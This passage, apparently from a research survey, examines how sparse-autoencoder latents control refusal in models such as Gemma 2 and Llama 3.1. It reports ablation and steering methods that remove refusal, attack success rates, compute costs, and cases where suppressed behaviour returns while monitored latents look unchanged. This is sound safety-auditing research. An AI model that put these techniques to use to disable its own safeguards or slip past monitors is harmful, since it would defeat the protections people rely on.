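$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the model's average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is now the gradient of the log-loss on the whole completion. The minus sign is there because the loss falls as the completion becomes more likely. They average over the tokens, subtract the score for the good completion from the score for the bad one, and average again over many pairs. The subtraction cancels much of what the two completions have in common.

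This version replaces a latent's contribution with its average value instead of zero. It also skips the encoder and uses the projection of the activation onto $d_i$, so two latents with nearly the same direction get nearly the same score, even if only one of them is active.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly (35 pairs), and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs inappropriately (148 pairs). For each, they took the 100 latents with the highest attribution difference and the 100 with the highest activation difference, and steered with each latent. GPT-5 graded the results of the first experiment. The attribution lists contained more latents that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same latent had the highest attribution difference in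 both experiments. It activated most strongly on heated political writing, and steering with it raised misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Neither experiment was about refusal, but the method should carry over when a model only sometimes refuses a prompt. When it refuses nearly every time, natural pairs of refusals and compliant answers are scarce, and an auditor has to get the compliant answer some other way, for example by removing the refusal direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions that the model itself produced, which suggests it would work less well on answers obtained this way.

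### Block-wise pruning

Prakash and colleagues selected candidate latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by cosine similarity, then narrowed them down by ablation. They skipped the earliest layers, where the latents mostly encode grammar. For each prompt, they ablated the ten most similar latents in each layer they searched, adding ten more per layer at a time until the model complied. They stopped at 200 per layer for Gemma and at ten for Llama, where ablation was already producing degenerate text.

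The pruning that follows does not generate answers. It uses the probability that the response begins with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", which Arditi and colleagues had found to track refusal closely. It begins with the whole pool ablated. At each step the algorithm draws five candidates at random, restores them, and computes

$$\Delta = \frac{\big|\,P(C \setminus K) - P(C \setminus (K \cup V))\,\big|}{P(C \setminus K)}$$

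Here $C$ is the pool, $K$ is the set of latents accepted so far, $V$ is the block of five, and $P(A)$ is the probability of "I" with the latents in $A$ ablated. The search adds the block to $K$ if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold and removes it from the pool otherwise. The researchers tried eight thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8, repeated each run with three random seeds, and kept only the latents that passed with all three.

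Because $\Delta$ is relative, a rise in the probability of "I" from 0.1% to 0.18% is enough to pass even the strictest threshold. The order of the draws also matters, because each block stays restored after its test whether or not it passes. The model therefore has nearly the whole pool ablated when the first blocks are tested and almost nothing ablated by the last. Requiring agreement between three seeds reduces the influence of order, but the test still measures something somewhat different for each block.

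| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 861 | 861 |
| Successes before ablation | 4 | 71 |
| Attack success rate after ablation | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Distinct latents kept | 2,538 | 110 |
| Successes with random latents | 5 | 0 |

For the random control in the last row, Prakash and colleagues ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active latents on each prompt. They also adapted an activation-based method by O'Brien and colleagues, which picks latents that are active on at least a set number of tokens. The adapted method's best attack success rates were 0.10 for Gemma and 0.07 for Llama. So latents that resemble the refusal direction do affect refusal.

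The control is weaker evidence about the pruning, because the random latents came from the whole dictionary. Random sets of the same size drawn from the candidate pool would show whether pruning picks the right candidates or whether almost any of them would work.

### Is 110 simply the whole pool?

The 110 candidate latents for Llama are almost certainly ten from each of eleven layers. The refusal direction came from the 13th layer, and the search left out the first two, which leaves eleven. The examples that Prakash and colleagues list run from the third layer to the 13th, and they drew random latents for a human study from the same range. The pool is also the same for every prompt, because the cosine similarity between two fixed directions does not depend on the prompt.

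So every candidate survived pruning on at least one prompt, which is a very low bar. Suppose a latent passes on only 1% of prompts, by luck. Its chance of appearing at least once in 861 prompts is

$$1 - 0.99^{861} \approx 99.98\%$$

Gemma's total of 2,538 latents is also close to the size of its candidate pool. At 200 per layer over about 14 layers, the pool would hold about 2,800 latents, and the total is 91% of that. Most of the gap between the two models' totals comes from taking up to 200 candidates per layer in Gemma and ten in Llama, so the gap is weak evidence that refusal involves far more latents in Gemma.

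The pruning may still have helped on individual prompts. Ablating the full Llama pool tended to ruin the text, but ablating the final sets produced successful attacks on 70% of prompts. A reader would need to know how many latents were kept for each prompt, and how often the same ones recur, to judge how concentrated refusal is.

### Combining similarity with attribution

In the same two models, Yeo and colleagues took the ten latents per layer with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction, scored them by attribution using ten-step integrated gradients, and kept the top 20 for each prompt. Attribution of this kind normally compares a harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same length. To avoid needing such a pair, they compared the model's activations on a harmful prompt with its activations on the same prompt after removing the refusal direction.

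They tested four ways of choosing the latents on 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They scaled the chosen latents' activations, and the HarmBench classifier judged answers of up to 256 tokens. Similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, where it probably favoured latents near the layer that supplied the direction. Attribution alone did poorly. On Gemma it ranked latents for "creativity" and "programming syntax" highly, presumably because they affect the first word of the answer. The combined method found effective latents in both models.

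The combined method also harmed the model's other abilities less than choosing latents by activation difference did. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 62.2% without intervention, 60.1% with the combined method and 23.2% with activation difference. But on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the combined method reduced Llama's accuracy from 81.7% to 77.6%, the largest drop of any method tested.

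These results are hard to compare with the pruning study for two reasons. Yeo and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations, which pushes the model away from refusal more strongly than setting them to zero. On Gemma, the success score ranged from 29 to 75 depending on how hard they pushed. They also chose the latents for each prompt and tested them on that same prompt. They acknowledge this, and it suited their aim of explaining particular refusals, but the scores do not show that a fixed set of 20 latents would work on new prompts.

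### Harm latents and refusal latents

In the same study, the researchers examined whether a model represents harm separately from refusal. They took seven categories of harmful request that the models refused more than 80% of the time and found the most important latents for each. Seven latents appeared in all the categories for Gemma, and ten for Llama. The researchers called these shared latents refusal latents and treated the rest as harm latents.

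Intervening on the shared latents weakened refusal much more than intervening on the category-specific ones, even within the category that the specific ones came from. In Llama, the specific latents had little effect by themselves. But suppressing these harm latents reduced the activity of the shared refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a random set 100 times larger. This fits a chain in which detecting a kind of harm activates general refusal latents, which then produce the refusal.

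The labels are rough because they come from counting categories. Some latents in the harm group were active across several categories and seemed to concern violence, legal terms or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest that there may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal. Latents also had to resemble the refusal direction to enter the candidate pool, so the search excluded any harm latents that did not.

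The split helped to explain jailbreaks. When disguising a harmful request succeeded, the refusal latents were 73% less active in Gemma than on the blunt version, and 40% less active in Llama. When the disguise failed, they were only 18% less active in Gemma and 10% less active in Llama. Successful disguises reduced the activity of the harm latents by 49% in Gemma but by only 10% in Llama. The Llama result, at least, is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding, from their work with directions, that recognition of harm can largely survive a successful jailbreak.

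### Counting forward passes

A rough formula for the compute that a search takes is

$$C \approx 2P \times n \times q \times (p + a)$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $n$ is the number of prompts, $q$ is the number of interventions tried on each prompt, $p$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, and $a$ is the length of the answer the model has to generate. When the search ablates every latent separately, $q$ is the number of layers times the width of the dictionary. Doubling any of these quantities then doubles the cost, except that doubling $p$ or $a$ alone has a smaller effect.

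An auditor can skip many of those ablations, because ablating a latent that is inactive on a prompt has no effect. With 50 active latents per token and a 50-token prompt, at most 2,500 latents per layer can be active. That reduces the 903 million passes to at most 69 million.

Block pruning needs one forward pass for each block, plus an initial pass. A pool of 110 latents has 22 blocks, so a run takes 23 passes. With eight thresholds and three seeds, there are 24 runs, or 552 passes per prompt. For Gemma's pool of about 2,800 latents, the same procedure takes 13,464 passes per prompt. Prakash and colleagues mention "thousands of forward passes", which fits this count if they mean passes per prompt.

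Most of those passes are avoidable. Each block stays restored whether or not it meets the threshold, so a given random order produces the same measurements at every threshold. One run per seed could therefore cover all eight thresholds.

Plain attribution takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. The backward pass only needs gradients for the activations, not the weights, so it takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The total is therefore equivalent to about three forward passes. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes the equivalent of about 22 forward passes, or about 642 for a 32-layer model if the software has to interpolate one layer at a time.

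| Search on 861 prompts | Forward passes or equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ablate all 1,048,576 latents | 903 million |
| Ablate only the active ones | At most 69 million |
| Block pruning, pool of 2,800 | 11.6 million, or 1.4 million with reuse |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 550,000 |
| Block pruning, pool of 110 | 475,000, or 59,000 with reuse |
| Integrated gradients, all layers together | 19,000 |
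| Plain attribution | 2,600 |

The pruning rows don't count the full answers that Prakash and colleagues generated while enlarging the pool, up to 20 for each Gemma prompt. None of the rows covers combinations of latents. Testing every pair in a pool of 2,800 latents on 861 prompts would take 3.4 billion passes, more than ablating every Llama latent one at a time.

### What one token misses

Most of these savings depend on scoring the first token of the answer. Generating 256 tokens after a 50-token prompt takes about six times as much arithmetic as reading the prompt alone. In practice the gap in running time is larger, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

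The first token indicates refusal fairly well in an unmodified model, but less reliably after an intervention. A helpful answer can begin with "I", as in "I can help with that", and a refusal can begin with "Unfortunately". A model can also start helpfully and then decline, or produce nonsense that doesn't start with "I". A search that optimises for this token will favour latents that control how answers open, some of which may have little to do with whether the model helps. Yeo and colleagues blame this for the poor results of attribution alone, so they restricted attribution to latents near the refusal direction.

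One-token scores also do not distinguish refusing from deflecting. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* uses three measures to capture the difference: whether the answer is a refusal, how far it complies on a scale from 0 to 5, and how often it uses refusal vocabulary. An intervention could change the vocabulary without changing compliance.

As a compromise between scoring one token and generating an answer, an auditor can write a refusal and a compliant answer in advance and measure the probability the model assigns to each. This is much faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens of a ready-made text in parallel. Dupre la Tour and Mossing score whole completions this way. For 861 prompts with two 256-token completions each, plain attribution would take the equivalent of about 32,000 prompt-only passes, still far fewer than block pruning needed for either model.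 Because this method measures the probability of two particular texts, the auditor still needs to do a final check on freely generated answers.

### Larger models

The table below applies the formula to three models, with 861 prompts of 50 tokens each. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, like Llama 3.3 70B. The trillion-parameter model is the assumed one from the previous section, with 60 layers and 30 billion active parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32,768 latents per layer, and the other two have 65,536. The times are estimates for a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

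| Search | 8B | 70B | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate every latent, score one token | 500 GPU-hours | 22,000 | 7,100 |
| Ablate every latent, generate 256 tokens | 3,100 GPU-hours | 134,000 | 43,000 |
| Plain attribution, score one token | Seconds | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| Test the top 100 latents with 256-token answers | 0.3 GPU-hours | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Searching the trillion-parameter model takes less compute than searching the 70-billion-parameter one because it uses fewer parameters for each token. With a million latents per layer, the figures in the first two rows for the larger models would grow 16-fold. Ablating every latent of the 70-billion-parameter model would then take about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations even with one-token scoring, more than training GPT-3 took.

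These figures are optimistic, because Goodfire's tuned run on Kimi K2 reached only about a quarter of the assumed speed per GPU, and generating answers is slower still. Reasoning models need more compute because they write long chains of thought before answering. With 4,000 generated tokens, testing the top 100 latents of the trillion-parameter model would take about 15 GPU-hours by the formula and perhaps several hundred in practice. Anyone who can run the model at all has enough compute for this.

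No one appears to have published a causal search for refusal latents in a model above 30 billion parameters. The largest model searched this way seems to be Gemma 2 9B. Joad and colleagues examined it at three layers, and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) examined it at one. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* tested SAE-based safety interventions on models with 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters, also at one layer each. Arditi and colleagues had already studied the refusal direction, which doesn't require an SAE, in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

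This gap is due partly to a shortage of public SAEs, not to the compute needed for the search. Joad and colleagues had to leave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model out of their latent analysis because they found no public SAE for that exact version. Attribution also needs gradients, which software built for fast inference normally does not compute, so an auditor of a very large model would have to run the model in slower research code spread over many GPUs.

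Publicly available resources are already enough for a first search on a model with more than 30 billion parameters. If Goodfire's single-layer SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has about 65,000 latents, ablating each one on 861 prompts with one-token scoring would take about 270 GPU-hours. Ranking the latents by attribution and then generating full answers for only the top 100 would take a few GPU-hours.

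## Checking that the latents found are causal, specific and complete

A search gives an auditor a list of latents whose ablation makes the model comply with more harmful requests. The list alone does not show that the unedited model relies on these latents to refuse, that they affect little besides refusal, or that nothing else in the model would produce refusals without them.

### Steering a latent versus finding one the model uses

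Steering often pushes a latent far beyond the activations it takes on ordinary prompts. Suppose a latent never rises above 4 on ordinary prompts, and a neuron in a later layer adds $\max(0,\ 0.5z - 5)$ to a refusal score, where $z$ is the latent's activation. On those prompts the neuron adds nothing, because $0.5 \times 4 - 5$ is negative. If a researcher steers the latent to 20, the neuron adds 5 and the model may refuse. Steering a latent can therefore cause refusals even if the latent contributes nothing to the refusals the model normally produces.

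Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured this gap for a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model does not recognise. Steering with this latent makes the model decline to answer questions for lack of knowledge, not because of harm. In their replication, steering raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. Setting the latent to a high but natural value, only at the last token of the name, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at that same token to the value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

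Che and Li also propose tests that use only natural values. Take prompts that show the behaviour and matched prompts that do not, and let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be the average behaviour on each kind when nothing is edited. Let $B_{0 \leftarrow 1}$ be the average after copying the latent's value from each prompt with the behaviour into its match, and $B_{1 \leftarrow 0}$ the average after copying in the other direction. Then

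$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_{0 \leftarrow 1} - B_0}{B_1 - B_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_1 - B_{1 \leftarrow 0}}{B_1 - B_0}$$

Installation measures how much of the natural difference appears in the prompts without the behaviour, and removal measures how much disappears from the prompts with it. A further test, rescue, first weakens the behaviour with an edit earlier in the model, then restores the latent's natural value and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. A score of 1 means that the whole difference appears, disappears or comes back, and 0 means that none of it does.

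| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two single latents account for little of the difference, and all four of their intervals include zero. The 147 latents in the last row pass these tests, but they were tested together, on subject–verb agreement in a tiny model. The Llama direction at its natural value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. A low removal score is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a latent.

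The refusal direction did better, raising refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts when set to a natural value. Removing it at one layer and one token lowered refusals by only 6 points, compared with 45 when Che and Li ablated it at every layer and token. Che and Li did not test refusal latents this way, and apparently nobody else has.

Existing evidence on refusal latents is mostly about control. Yeo and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations, which always takes them outside their natural range because latents in their SAEs are never negative. Prakash and colleagues set latents to zero. Zero is a natural value for each latent on its own, but zeroing hundreds together may create a combination that no prompt produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing a component as one dose among many, and this dose can also fall outside the range of natural activations.

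### Latents that look right but have no effect

A latent can also have the right direction and never be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a toy model where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one on it, and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. Bal called a latent causally inert if it was never active when its feature was present, so that ablating it would change nothing.

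In the first run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 latents were inert (77%), compared with 2 of 22 for the good one (9%). The 77% covers all 22 pairs, including bad matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert latents as passing the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90. In a more controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 latents that passed the threshold were inert in the poor SAE (17%), and again 2 of 22 in the good one. In a small test on GPT-2 with a looser threshold, 1 of 7 latents was inert.

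The good SAE's two inert latents had cosines above 0.999. In each case, two features pointed in opposite directions and shared a latent. Because the encoder only passes positive values, the latent was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Pushing the latent below zero still produced the other feature very precisely, so it steered well even though that feature never activated it in normal use. Any search that selects latents by decoder direction, like the one by Prakash and colleagues, can pick up latents like this. Checking whether each candidate is active on the relevant prompts takes one forward pass per prompt.

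Being active is not enough either. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, describe two features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. They had similar top examples and promoted similar words, but only one changed the answer when suppressed. The other mattered when the question was about the hexadecimal colour code for green. (These features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a module's output instead of rebuilding an activation.)

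Goel and colleagues tested whether a feature's connections to later features help to predict which of several similar features will steer the model. They made ten groups of three to five similar features, with one effective feature in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only each feature's top examples, which are the usual way to decide what a feature does. It scored 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and its strongest downstream connections. Downstream connections help to choose which features to test first, but those features still need to be tested.

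### What else the latents do

Even a latent that causes refusal may affect much else. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer by amplifying such a latent. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on one layer, collected the latents active during a single refusal, and tested which of them increased refusals on 250 prompts. They then fixed the best one at a high value.

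| Measure | No steering | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

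Steering made the model much more resistant to attacks, but at the strong setting its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's responses to benchmark questions. The model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. A system prompt about safety reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.4% and left MMLU at 68.0%, so a model can be made more cautious without losing this much ability.

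O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that benchmark scores fell because refusal shares machinery with general abilities, but the steering method is the likelier cause. It holds a latent at a high value on every token, whether or not the latent is relevant to the prompt. In their control experiment, amplifying an unrelated latent associated with Western philosophy also lowered the scores, sometimes by more. The steered model also made factual errors, such as crediting Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B produced a milder version of the same trade-off, raising refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowering MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%.

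Ablating latents can also make a model worse at predicting text in general. Prakash and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss on a broad collection of documents, where a higher loss means worse prediction. Ablating the latents from their search raised Llama's loss from 2.46 to 3.35 and Gemma's from 3.40 to 3.55. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's loss at 2.46. They describe the increases from ablating latents as slight, which is fair for Gemma, but Llama's perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, rose from 12 to 29. Some of the change in Llama's refusals may therefore come from general damage to the model.

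### Whether the labels can be trusted

An auditor who wants to name the concepts behind a refusal needs labels that describe the latents correctly. Prakash and colleagues asked three people to assign 70 latents (40 from their search and 30 random) to five categories of harm, or to none, using each latent's automatic description and top examples. They also labelled the latents by activation, giving each latent every category that had at least one prompt on which it was active. The majority human answers agreed with the activation labels only 13.42% of the time.

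Prakash and colleagues suggest that a wider SAE would give cleaner latents. The labelling rule looks like at least as big a problem, because it counts any activation. Of the 23 random latents that were active on these prompts, 15 were active in all five categories, so most of them would be labelled under this rule as detectors of every kind of harm. A stricter rule would compare activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The automatic descriptions of the 110 latents found in Llama also give little support for the idea that these latents represent harm. Seven concern harm, violence or safety, 22 concern punctuation, and 59 fit no common theme.

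A better approach is to try to prove a label wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no latent passed every test.

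The same mistake is easy to make when studying refusal, because harmful prompts share a lot of vocabulary. An auditor could check whether a supposed "violence" latent is active on the XSTest benchmark's harmless question about killing a Python process, and whether it stays active on violent requests phrased in mild language.

### Latents that switch on when others are ablated

Prakash and colleagues found that, oddly, most of the latents from their search were not active on the prompts in question.

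| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents from the search | 2,538 | 110 |
| Inactive on the prompts | 1,656 | 77 |
| Successes out of 861, ablating all of them | About 284 | About 603 |
| Successes out of 861, leaving out the inactive ones | 103 | 372 |

Ablating a latent that stays at zero cannot change anything. Since the ablation was much less effective when it left out the latents that were silent on the prompt, at least some of them must have become active at some point. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these latents are dormant, meaning that they switch on once the ablation silences other latents, and that they help sustain the refusal. When the researchers ablated only the active latents, they saw others switch on within the prompt. A latent that is silent on the prompt might also become active later, while the model writes its answer.

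Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reviews earlier examples, including attention heads that take over when others are ablated and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model that compensate for each other. Part of the effect has a mundane cause. Models such as Llama and Gemma rescale the residual stream before each module reads it, dividing the vector by its root mean square. In the invented example from the first section, ablating the "dangerous request" latent changed the activation from $(2.0, 2.3, 1.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.2, -0.1, 1.1, 0.1)$. The third number, which carries the "question" feature, did not change, but after rescaling it goes from

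$$\frac{1.1}{1.62} \approx 0.68 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{1.1}{0.56} \approx 1.95$$

Later modules therefore receive a "question" feature that is almost three times stronger, which could push another latent over its threshold. Ablating one latent has much less effect in a real vector with thousands of numbers, but Prakash and colleagues ablated latents in many layers at once.

The tokens that activate the dormant latents also raise doubts about what these latents do. In Llama, about seven in ten activated on the special start-of-text token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in an unedited model the start token's vector is the same whatever the user asks. A latent that is active only there cannot detect a harmful request. It could still affect refusal, because all later tokens can attend to the start token, but it would do so on harmless prompts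 too.

The start token is also unusual because models tend to give it a huge activation, which serves as a default target for other tokens' attention. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on tokens like this, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs for three models represent features tied to the outsized component. Some of Llama's dormant latents may therefore reflect a disturbance to the start token, with no connection to harm. In Gemma, the dormant latents switched on across a wider range of tokens, and the start token accounted for only 16%.

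Prakash and colleagues also amplified dormant latents on the start token of harmless prompts. Gemma's responses described meditation as harmful, and at higher settings they described it as illegal and the model refused to discuss it. Llama mostly produced broken text with repeated "no"s. These latents are normally inactive there, so amplifying them always takes them outside their natural range. The Gemma result shows that they can push the model towards refusal, but not that they normally do.

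### Searching for combinations

A small example shows why dormant latents are hard to find. Suppose the model refuses when $R = z_A + z_B$ is above 1. Latent $A$ has activation 3, and latent $B$, in a later layer, has activation $\max(0,\ 2 - z_A)$.

| Ablated | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $R$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| $A$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| $B$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
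| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

Ablating latents one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Attribution gives $B$ a score of $0 \times 1 = 0$. Integrated gradients gives the same score, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the distance from the latent's current value to zero, and $B$'s value is already zero.

To measure an interaction directly, an auditor compares the effect of ablating two latents together with the sum of their separate effects:

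$$I_{AB} = \Delta R_{AB} - \Delta R_A - \Delta R_B = 3 - 1 - 0 = 2$$

A set of $n$ latents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 5,995 for Llama's 110 latents and about 3.2 million for Gemma's 2,538. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, scoring one token for every pair on all 861 prompts would take about 3 GPU-hours for Llama and roughly 400 for Gemma. A well-funded auditor could afford both, but testing Gemma's 2.7 billion triples would take over 300,000 GPU-hours.

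Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine instead, a method popular in recommendation systems, where most possible combinations of user and product never appear in the data. From the latents' activations $z_i$, it computes the prediction

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} (\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)\, z_i z_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the effect of latent $i$ alone. Each latent also has a learned vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ of 20 numbers, and the dot product of two latents' vectors is the weight for that pair. For 2,538 latents, this requires learning about 51,000 numbers instead of 3.2 million separate pair weights.

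They trained it on activations from 521 harmful and 521 harmless prompts, and it distinguished the two with 98% accuracy. They then looked for latents whose vectors resembled those of the latents already found, and ablated up to 2,000 of them. When these were added to the ablated set, apparently in place of the dormant latents, the attack success rate was 57% for Llama and 31% for Gemma. This recovered about half of the successes lost by leaving out the dormant latents in Llama, and about nine-tenths in Gemma.

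For comparison, Prakash and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is the same formula without the pair terms, and ablated the latents with the largest weights. Llama then complied with only 101 prompts, up from 71 with no ablation. They take the probe's weaker result as evidence that refusal latents interact non-linearly.

The comparison is not a fair test of that, because the factorization machine's candidates were chosen for their resemblance to latents that already affected refusal, and the probe's were not. The search with the factorization machine also covered 20 set sizes, compared with four for the probe. A fairer control would pick latents that resemble the known ones by a measure with no pair terms, such as how often they are active on the same prompts.

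The factorization machine is also limited as a way of finding causes. It learned to predict whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused or what would happen after an ablation. Its pair term contains $z_i z_j$, which is zero whenever either latent is inactive, and it trained on unedited runs, so it could not learn how a latent behaves after others are ablated.

Repeating the attribution after each round of ablation seems more promising. Once $A$ is ablated, $B$ has activation 2 and gets a score of 2. Each extra round takes only about as much compute per prompt as three forward passes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes related work by Gong and colleagues, who find backup components by checking which ones matter more after the main ones are removed. Repeated attribution still misses a latent that switches on only when the auditor ablates a combination the search doesn't cover.

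### More than one refusal direction

Ablation failed on about 30% of the prompts for Llama and 67% for Gemma, even with the dormant latents included. Either something outside the list kept the model refusing on those prompts, or the ablation damaged the model too much for it to give a harmful answer.

The search may have started from too narrow a definition of refusal. Joad and colleagues ablated their directions for 11 kinds of refusal one at a time and measured the share of previously refused prompts that the model stopped refusing. On a test pool covering all the kinds, this share was 0% to 14% in Gemma 2 9B, 14% to 39% in Llama 3 8B and 1% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they ablated a direction averaged over all the kinds, it was 81%, 70% and 87% respectively.

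So one direction can still account for most refusals if it comes from a broad sample of prompts. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30% to 50% for requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. That result is hard to reconcile with the very low single-category figures for Gemma, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. It is clearer that latents found with one kind of harmful prompt may not cover other kinds.

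Different directions can work through the same mechanism. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares three directions for refusals due to missing knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, which lie 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the model's activations along any of them made most wrong answers start with the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these became full refusals. Writing the opening words into the answer without changing the activations gave the same rate of full refusals. All three directions may therefore work by controlling how the answer begins.

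### What the sparse autoencoder leaves out

The remaining gap is the reconstruction error, which contains no latents to find. Because the refusal direction is a difference between averages, it splits exactly into a part that the SAE reconstructs and a part that it misses:

$$r = \big(\bar{\hat h}_H - \bar{\hat h}_S\big) + \big(\bar e_H - \bar e_S\big)$$

The bars denote averages over harmful prompts ($H$) and harmless ones ($S$). No ablation of latents can remove the second part, but an auditor can compute it from activations already collected during the search.

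Joad and colleagues come close to measuring this. They rebuilt each refusal direction from the top refusal latents alone, and the results had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the direction's squared length that the latents capture, so they miss about 6% to 28%. Part of what they miss lies in other latents and part in the reconstruction error.

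A small remainder can still matter if somebody exploits it. In tests that include refusal, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) shows that suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted latents stay fixed at their assigned values. A developer who monitors only those latents would not detect its return.

### What an auditor should report

Most of these checks take less compute than the search that found the latents. None of the refusal-latent studies described so far reports all of the checks.

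| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The latents cause refusal | The value given to each latent and its natural range; the layers and tokens edited; installation, removal and rescue scores with intervals; results for random latents from the same candidate pool |
| They are specific to refusal | Refusals of harmless prompts, benchmark scores and loss on ordinary text, with and without the intervention; the same figures for an unrelated latent; how many labels survive attempts to disprove them |
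| The list is complete | The share of prompts that the model still refuses after ablation, separately for each kind of request; how many latents were inactive beforehand; what another round of attribution finds; the share of the refusal direction in the reconstruction error; any layers without an SAE |

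## Repeating the audit with a different sparse autoencoder

The checks in the previous section all use the dictionary that produced the list of latents. But SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed (the number that sets those weights) can produce a different dictionary for the same model. If the latents behind refusal have no counterparts in a second dictionary, the list reflects the first SAE's training run as much as the model.

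### Matching latents between dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a researcher has to pair them by similarity. The usual method compares decoder directions. Latent $i$ in one dictionary counts as shared if

$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge \theta$$

where $d'_j$ are the directions in the other dictionary and $\theta$ is usually 0.7. This rule lets two latents match the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents that by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but it hardly changes the result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods' sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

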